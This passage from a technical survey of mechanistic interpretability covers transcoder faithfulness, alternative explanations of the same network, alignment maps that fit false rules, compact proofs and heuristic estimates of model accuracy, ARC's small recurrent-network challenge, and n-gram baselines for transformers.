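where p̂ is p scaled to length 1. The datapoint feature above writes (1, 1, 1), so its score is 1.73 − 1, or 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero. The measure needs to know which point to look for, and a high score isn't always a fault. Language models probably do memorise some texts, and a transcoder that represents them with datapoint features would be correct.

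### Matching the slopes

At p, the layer and the datapoint feature give the same output but have very different Jacobians. For the first three entries, with λ at 1, these are:

```
Layer       Datapoint feature
1 0 0       1 1 1
0 1 0       1 1 1
0 0 1       1 1 1
```

If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1), while the datapoint feature on its own returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

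Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive, so the penalty uses random vectors v instead:

average over v of ‖ J_layer v − J_transcoder v ‖²

This has the same expected value as the full squared difference, up to a constant factor, and takes little compute with ordinary backpropagation. In the toy model, it removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three entries stayed slightly distorted.

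We can reorder a layer's neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer computes. These changes alter the weights but not the Jacobian, which is a good reason to compare Jacobians instead of weights. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights, so it also reflects which neurons are active together.

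But a transcoder can satisfy the penalty in unhelpful ways. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep slope while being barely active, so it adds little to some sparsity penalties. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing. A transcoder that reproduced all ten components would be harder to read and no more informative.

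Olah presents all this as preliminary, and it concerns one artificial layer. Real transcoders seem to have a related problem. In late layers, all six that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on Jacobian alignment than the MLP's most active neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a testbed in which the true features are known. A transcoder there had a normalised reconstruction error of only 0.01, but the vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. Sparse autoencoders did worse on both measures, so lower error went with better features, but even a very low error left a substantial mismatch.

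### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the model's mechanism, because it can turn a two-step computation into two separate one-step computations.

Consider a network with four inputs, each 1 or −1, that determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

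i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. If c and d differ, one of g and h is 1. The final neuron, i, is therefore 1 only when both pairs differ.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder trained on the 16 possible inputs reproduces both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each respond to one of the four inputs for which i should be 1, and they write i directly. The resulting graph shows i coming straight from the inputs, but in the real network i depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers leaves i at zero on every input. Separate transcoders for the two layers recover the second step correctly.

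The training objective encourages the shortcut because, once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little or nothing to the sparsity penalty. Some penalties count only active features. Others also grow with the length of everything a feature writes, taken as one long vector, so a feature that writes to four layers gets twice the penalty, rather than four times the penalty, of a feature that writes to one layer at the same strength. Penalizing each layer separately would remove this advantage, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this hardly changed how active features were spread across layers.

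Larger models may have the same problem, but the evidence is indirect because their mechanisms aren't known. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders with matched training had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top answer in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders, the contributions came about equally from all layers.

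The two tools can also give different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software licence includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". For the word "sell", separate transcoders in Gemma 2 2B show one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to this group and makes the prediction look like simple recall. The suppression result favours the separate transcoders' account, but it's possible that the model recalls the text in one step and that the separate transcoders add structure it doesn't have.

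Researchers disagree about whether a skipped step matters if the predictions are right. Some think an unfaithful explanation is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, so the Boolean example would be more convincing if the transcoder failed on inputs other than 1 and −1. Others think faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two programs could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, and comparing their outputs would never reveal the difference.

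The Boolean network can illustrate both views. A one-step version of i, written by hand, is the sum of four terms of the form

ReLU( ±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3 )

with one term for each choice of signs. This version agrees with the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, fractions included. Outside that range the two can differ: if a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, the network gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. Someone who only needs predictions within the range can use either. Someone who wants to monitor or edit the intermediate result needs to know that e, f, g and h feed into i, and the one-step version gets this wrong even where its outputs are perfect.

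### How many explanations fit one network

Several different explanations can also pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Its main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

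They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every circuit and ran each one with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a successful circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its activity and with the labels of the neurons feeding it. Starting from two candidate formulas for the algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates, and required every interchange intervention to give the predicted output.

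| Search | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Consistent labellings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuit and labelling combined | 45,543 |
| Perfect placements of the two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect placements, so even a perfect score on interchange interventions didn't determine which one the network used.

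As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

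These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, a distinction that matters more for editing the network than for knowing which algorithm it uses. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise. A task with more varied inputs would probably rule out more candidates, though the handwriting result suggests that many can remain.

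Whether we need a unique explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction and control without being the only one that works, and that classical mechanics has long had two formulations with identical predictions. If uniqueness does matter, choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because size could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for every part it leaves out.

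### Alignment maps that can fit anything

The XOR search matched variables to groups of neurons. Larger models often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually look for it with an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of the coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back:

new activations = φ⁻¹( φ(base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(source) )

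Training adjusts φ until the model's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's. φ is usually a rotation, but it can take other forms under the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when an algorithm counts as a simplified description of a network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the test is uninformative without some such restriction, because if φ can be any invertible function, practically any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that activations at every layer still identify the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. If the activations identify both inputs, a sufficiently complicated φ can work like a lookup table that sends each pair to whatever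 activations produce the required answer. φ then supplies the algorithm, and the network only has to turn activations into outputs.

Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They tested Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task, using an algorithm with one variable that records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every step from the beginning of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

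The maps worked on new sentences, so they had not just memorised the training examples, but they failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that a researcher with good reason to think a variable is linearly represented should restrict φ to linear functions. Without such a reason, the researcher has no principled way to trade off the accuracy of φ against its complexity.

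*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a reply from defenders of causal abstraction, accepts the theorem. It keeps the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, since even a contrived map gives some control over the network, but denies that every implemented algorithm is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find it. The paper's example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child uses a general rule, it should also work when arrows replace the faces. The map that fails on new names does not generalise in this way.

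Restricting φ to linear functions is not a complete safeguard. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a model's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Its example is a false grammar rule that pairs "the man" with "is" and "the woman" with "are". Suppose two numbers describe the activations: g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and n is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The model's verb depends only on n. Changing the coordinates from (g, n) to (g + n, g) is linear and invertible. In the new coordinates, g + n is 0 for "the woman" and −2 for "the man". If we copy the 0 into the sentence about the man and leave g at −1, n becomes 1 and the model outputs "are". The false rule predicts this result, even though gender has no effect on the model's verb.

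This also happened in real models. In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates gave strong support for the false rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map appeared to find the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. The MIB benchmark had proposed this variable as a plausible part of the model's method, but rotations alone had failed to find it. Swapping the variable changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as a missing carry should. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two coordinates, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the simpler explanation is that addition hardly depends on those two coordinates.

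Plotting the two coordinates gave further evidence. For subject–verb number agreement, a real feature, activations for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For the false rule and the carry variable, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

### Comparing networks without stating an explanation

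If many explanations fit each network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work in the same way than to explain how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two explanations as equivalent if they fit the same networks. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method unchanged. They measure how close two networks are by how well a linear function converts one's activations into the other's. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably share a method. The score runs from 0, when a network is always closer to its own variants, to 1, when there is no difference.

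They first tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

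On the Mary-and-John task, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, compared with 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. However, models in a family also share training data and design, which could also make their activations similar. The method requires already knowing the circuit, because a variant that altered a component the task needs might no longer use the same mechanism. Within those limits, the method could help check a hand-weighted transformer against the model it is supposed to explain.

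### Tests that can separate two mechanisms

An intervention is most useful when rival explanations predict different results and researchers write down the predictions beforehand. Šekrst and Geld discuss Anthropic's example of Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph shows a "Texas" feature that leads to "Austin". If that is right, replacing the feature with one for California should give "Sacramento", and it did. The answer came from the original model, so a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would probably have predicted an effect that didn't occur. However, the features still came from the transcoder, and Šekrst and Geld regard this kind of test as the best available standard but not proof.

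In the toy model from earlier sections, the obvious rivals are the two-rule program, which finds B in a single lookup, and a program with a separate previous-token step. Suppose D also appears somewhere in the input. We can edit the previous-token head's output so that the mark "preceded by A" disappears from B's position and appears at D's:

| Test | Model | One-step program | Two-step program |
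|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input "A B … A" | B | B | B |
| Ordinary input "A C … A" | C | C | C |
| Mark moved from B to D | D | B | D |

The third test distinguishes the programs because the one-step program has nothing that corresponds to the mark, so its answer can't change. Testing more ordinary inputs like the first two would never distinguish them.

Jacobians are useful when the approximation takes continuous inputs, as a transcoder does. They are worth comparing on frequently repeated texts as well as ordinary ones, because repetition produced Olah's datapoint feature. For a program that reads tokens, which has no Jacobian, we can change one token at a time and compare how its output and the transformer's change.

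Any search that fits a map or a circuit to the model should also be tested with an explanation known to be false. A researcher can repeat the search with a nonsense rule, like the one about gender and verbs, or on a copy of the model with random weights. In the addition study, the coordinates that seemed to carry the one could also be used to change answers by amounts other than 10, which no account of carrying would predict. If a false explanation scores as well as the proposed one, the score is not evidence for either, and the proposed explanation needs to succeed where the false one fails, for instance on names or numbers that were not in the data used to find it.

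## Deriving the model's performance from the explanation

An explanation that works on new names and numbers has still been tested only on a sample of inputs. A stricter test is to use the model's weights and the explanation to deduce how well the model performs, without sampling its outputs. The deduced figure should be close to the true one and take much less computation than running the model on every possible input, which gives an exact answer without explaining the model's behavior.

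Suppose the toy model's copying head always adds 2.4 to the right answer's lead over each of the other candidates. The direct path adds an amount that depends on the tokens and is never below −1.5. We can look this amount up in a table computed from the weights. Nobody has explained the other two heads, but their weights limit their combined effect to between −1 and 1. The lead is then at least 2.4 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.1, so we can't prove that the model is always right. But if the table shows that the direct path adds −1.4 or less on only 2% of inputs, we have proved an accuracy of at least 98% without running the model. If the limits on the unexplained heads were −2 and 2, we would have to count every input where the direct path adds −0.4 or less as a mistake.

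### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derived the performance of trained transformers from explanations of how they work. They trained 151 small models, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

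The head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The score hardly depends on which number is attending, so the table of scores is close to rank one, meaning that a single column multiplied by a single row almost reproduces it. The table's largest singular value is about 7,800, and the next is 13. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of these.

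Each proof has two parts: a computation that produces a number from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation it requires. They describe the method as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts of the model are assumed to take the values that lower its accuracy the most, rather than being set to zero or to an average.

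The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. The cubic proof needs far fewer because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, the proof checks simpler sequences that keep the largest and last numbers but contain only one other number, such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. If the model is right on all the simpler sequences that can be made from these numbers, then by convexity it is also right on the original sequence. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

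The subcubic proofs avoid checking combinations of three numbers. They treat every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful such number, and they assume the worst direct path for any last number instead of checking each pair. Some also replace tables with low-rank approximations.

| Proof | Operations (nearest power of 2) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
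| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, low-rank attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, low-rank attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Subcubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and its lower bound on accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing compute by a further factor of about 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. The low-rank versions don't noticeably reduce compute at this size, probably because they still multiply out the copying matrices, for which Gross and colleagues found no shortcut.

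The last row of the table shows how much one piece of understanding can improve the guaranteed accuracy. Suppose a sum has two terms, −y and y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −0.1 or 0.1. The sum equals z, so it is never below −0.1. If we take the worst case of each term separately, we set y to 10 in the first term and 0 in the second, and get −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. If we know that the second term depends mostly on y, we can move its average over z into the first term. The two terms are then 0 and z, and the worst case is −0.1 again. In the real models, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

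The proofs also gave a way to grade an explanation. Some of the 151 models had attention scores closer to rank one than others, so the rank-one account was more faithful to them. With the method of proof held fixed, these models got tighter bounds. For the strategy with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in the ratio of the two largest singular values (which averaged about 620) went with an increase of about two percentage points in the bound, measured as a share of true accuracy. The ratio explained 41% of the variation in the bound. This relationship partly follows from the method, since the proof assumes the worst case for the part of the attention scores that isn't rank one. For the same reason, the bound is a reasonable measure of faithfulness.

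### Why small unexplained terms ruin the bound

In these models, attention also depends slightly on where a number appears in the sequence. Setting this dependence to zero changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so it would seem irrelevant in an ablation test. But a proof has to account for it by using its worst possible effect on every sequence.

The problem gets much worse when several small terms combine. A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the table of attention scores, which is a product of several weight matrices. A rank-one approximation of the whole product has a small error. Approximating each matrix separately also leaves only small errors, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger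 than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the difficulty would remain even for someone who understood everything that can be understood about the model. They tested only one-layer models without MLPs, and deeper models have many more places for errors to combine.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later extended the method to networks that carry out the operation of a mathematical group, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. It found a lot of internal structure missed by earlier researchers who had claimed to understand these networks. Proofs based on its more complete account gave bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the account. A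 failed proof can therefore be a sign that the explanation is wrong, but the bound may just be loose, and someone has to look inside the network to find out which.

### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, thinks proofs are too strict for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but if we treat the digits as random, a tenth is the obvious estimate.

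A heuristic explanation is a best guess based on the assumption that the parts of a network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relationship. Researchers can revise the guess if they find more structure. Those who study circuits already reason this way informally. When they say that one curve-detecting neuron drives another, they assume without proof that no third neuron cancels its effect.

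Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the idea to a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers, with the same architecture as the models in the proofs. The estimate is of the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. Its steps are roughly as follows:

1. Fix the largest number and the last number. Use the weights to work out the attention score of the largest number and the distribution of scores for the others.
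2. Treat these scores as independent, and work out how much attention each position gets. Average over the possible last numbers.
3. Work out the distribution of each logit, treating the terms that add up to it as independent.
4. Convert the logits into a probability for the right answer, and average over the possible largest numbers.

The program stores each distribution as ten values, each the average of one tenth of the distribution. The whole estimate takes about three seconds. It came to 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%.

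The cubic proof guaranteed only 95.3%, but the comparison is rough because the proofs dealt with sequences of four numbers and counted correct top answers. The model is also so accurate that a guess of 100% would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points. In a more demanding test, Wu added random noise to the weights to make 100 worse models, and the estimates were about 2.5 points too high on average. Using more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, so part of the excess may come from the coarse approximation. Correlations that the independence assumptions ignore could also contribute. Unlike a proof, this method can overstate accuracy, but its estimate was much closer to the true figure.

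### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate because the explanation behind it is good or because the explanation has enough adjustable parts to fit anything. ARC's surprise accounting charges for both inaccuracy and adjustable parts in the same unit, bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth one bit. The formula is

total surprise = bits in the explanation + bits left over

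The explanation uses up bits whenever it relies on a check that could have come out differently. The remaining bits measure how unlikely the model's behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

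| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so once we notice that the last gate is an OR, each of the 256 outputs has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The explanation in the last row accounts for every output, because one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other and "X or not X" is always true. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the surprise by itself, but the final explanation depends on it.

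To decide when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, both measured in bits. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this full understanding. By the same rule, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

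### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters and invited other researchers to explain them. The collection includes transformers, but the case studies in the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* are all recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network has no attention heads. It reads its input one number at a time and updates a short list of values, the hidden state h:

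new h = ReLU(W h + w x)

Here x is the latest number, W is a matrix and w is a list of input weights. After the last number, another matrix turns h into logits. These networks show how demanding the test is, but we can't infer from their mechanisms how a transformer would do the same task.

The networks have to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten weights.

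A hand-set version is easy to follow. The neurons receive each number with weights of 1 and −1, and each neuron feeds back into itself with a weight of −1 and into the other with a weight of 1. After both numbers, the hidden state is

neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), neuron 2 = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

Neuron 1 is active only if x₀ is smaller, and the output weights make it raise the logit for x₀'s position and lower the other logit. Neuron 2 does the reverse, so the network is always right.

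The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. The lead of x₁'s logit over x₀'s is

lead = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. There are six possible cases, each covering a wedge-shaped region of the plane of inputs. The network is right if the lead is positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger. In four of the regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that it makes no mistakes. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, and there the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048.

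The network therefore errs only on inputs between the lines x₀ = x₁ and a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which bound two wedges with angles of about 1/4,096 of a radian each. Together the wedges cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a full circle, so the predicted error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This deduction takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

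ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four feedback weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| The coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Left over | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training applied, because training probably had to push the coefficients together. ARC did not measure that optimisation, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement. The method also won't scale to long sequences, because it checks the regions one at a time and their number grows exponentially with sequence length.

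### Features without an estimate

For each of three networks, ARC learned enough to set the weights of a better one by hand:

| Trained network | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-set network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters, 2 numbers | About 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 parameters, 3 numbers | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 parameters, 10 numbers | 95.3% | 99% |

Even the 32-parameter network has too many regions for brute force to count as an adequate explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate of accuracy roughly matched sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

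The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and here the Alignment Research Center looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated pair. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds that sum. If the network reads 1, 3 and 2, this happens:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
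|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The sum is always the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative). Neuron 7 gives the difference between this maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same with a maximum that leaves out one recent number. Such maxima help with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. The hand-set network uses 22 neurons to compute ten such maxima, each leaving out a different position.

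The descriptions of five neurons are a discovery about the network, but ARC could not turn them into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and no known role, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-set network. The five descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. Nobody has tracked how those errors affect the accuracy estimate.

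The hand-set network can't be used to derive the trained network's accuracy, because it is a better solution to the task, not an approximation of the trained network. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences and the hand-set one on about 1%, so the hand-set one can reproduce at most about a fifth of the trained network's mistakes. Knowing about the maxima makes it less surprising that the trained network does well, but doesn't explain why its accuracy is 95.3% instead of 90% or 99%.

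ARC therefore set the challenge of estimating this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the estimate's squared error over many altered networks.

Several people responded with more findings about the neurons. One showed that a few quantities, including the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, closely predict the values of four neurons. Another found that the network can be treated as linear once one knows which neurons are active at each step. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, asked whether one such argument could become an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. Hilton later described the progress as "fairly marginal" and said the challenge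 was not much closer to being solved.

### Matching the efficiency of sampling

The challenge is one case of a general conjecture that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the matching sampling principle. If we estimate a network's average output from N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation should be able to do at least as well, using no more computation than N runs, up to a constant factor. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights.

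"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example. Suppose a simple argument from the weights predicts an average output of 0, but we run the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it can't extrapolate from those 100 inputs to the rest without an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

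An explanation that just contained the answer would defeat the purpose, so ARC asks for a family of estimates. For each one, part of the input is chosen at random and held fixed, and the estimator has to predict the average output over the rest.

The explanation doesn't have to be readable. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and that an algorithm would use it. A hand-written program that led to a good estimate would therefore go beyond what the principle requires.

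So far the clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the values at each layer by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method calculates how each layer changes these statistics, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations. However, it often takes longer to run because nobody has optimised the code.

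The cumulant method's advantage over sampling is greater for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, the cumulant method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes ARC's plan to estimate how often a powerful AI would fail catastrophically, even if no such failure has appeared in a sample, and then to train the AI to lower that estimate.

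The method doesn't carry over to trained networks. It tracks the simplest departures from a Gaussian, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that training can make particular complicated departures much more important. An explanation would have to specify which ones to track. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest in 2026 to improve on it, but only for random networks. According to Hilton, the best entries in the warm-up round seemed to feed cumulant estimates into learned networks, which improves the score but doesn't obviously add to understanding.

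ARC had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal test. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, where N is the sampling budget. Because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the total squared error over all budgets is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite. If so, researchers could have searched for mechanistic estimators by looking for that property alone. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement, which makes the conjecture very likely false. They verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

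The matching sampling principle still holds, since it requires only that an estimate do as well as sampling. But the formal test had another weakness, which is that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often pass it too, even though they only run the network on inputs spread more evenly than random ones and average the results. An accurate estimate that takes little compute is therefore evidence for an explanation only if the estimate was deduced from that explanation.

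## Deciding whether a partial explanation is meaningful

No explanation of a language model is complete enough for us to deduce the model's performance from it. Existing explanations cover one task, a few heads or some fraction of the loss, and an agreement score doesn't establish whether such a partial explanation is meaningful. Five checks help, and each prevents a different mistake. A meaningful explanation outperforms a trivial baseline of the same size, becomes more accurate with each added piece, stays accurate on new inputs, predicts the results of interventions, and serves a stated purpose.

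### N-gram rules as a rival

Comparing an explanation with a trivial baseline keeps us from crediting it for agreement that almost any predictor would achieve. For a language model, the obvious baseline is an n-gram rule, which has no layers or attention. It looks up the last few tokens in the training text and counts what came next.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often such rules give a transformer's top prediction. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and for each one it either keeps the token, drops it, or ignores its identity. If a story's next words are "Roxy loved to", one rule counts what followed every "loved to" that came two tokens after a full stop. At each token, Nguyen compared the predictions of all 378 distinct rules with the model's and selected the closest.

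| | TinyStories, 160 million parameters | Wikipedia, 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Closest of the 378 rules, selected at each token | 79% | 68% |
| One fixed rule, which uses the longest match available | 57% | 44% |
| The model's own accuracy on the actual next token | 70% | 55% |

The top row is much less impressive than it looks, because each rule is chosen using the model's output. Choosing among 378 rules can reveal up to 8.6 bits about that output at every token. The TinyStories model's loss is about 1.6 bits per token, so the choice of rule could in principle carry more information than is needed to identify the next token. Nguyen points out that with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each predicting that word with certainty, the match would always be 100%. The real rules do better than this extreme case, since adding more flexible ones also brought the full predicted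 distributions closer to the model's.

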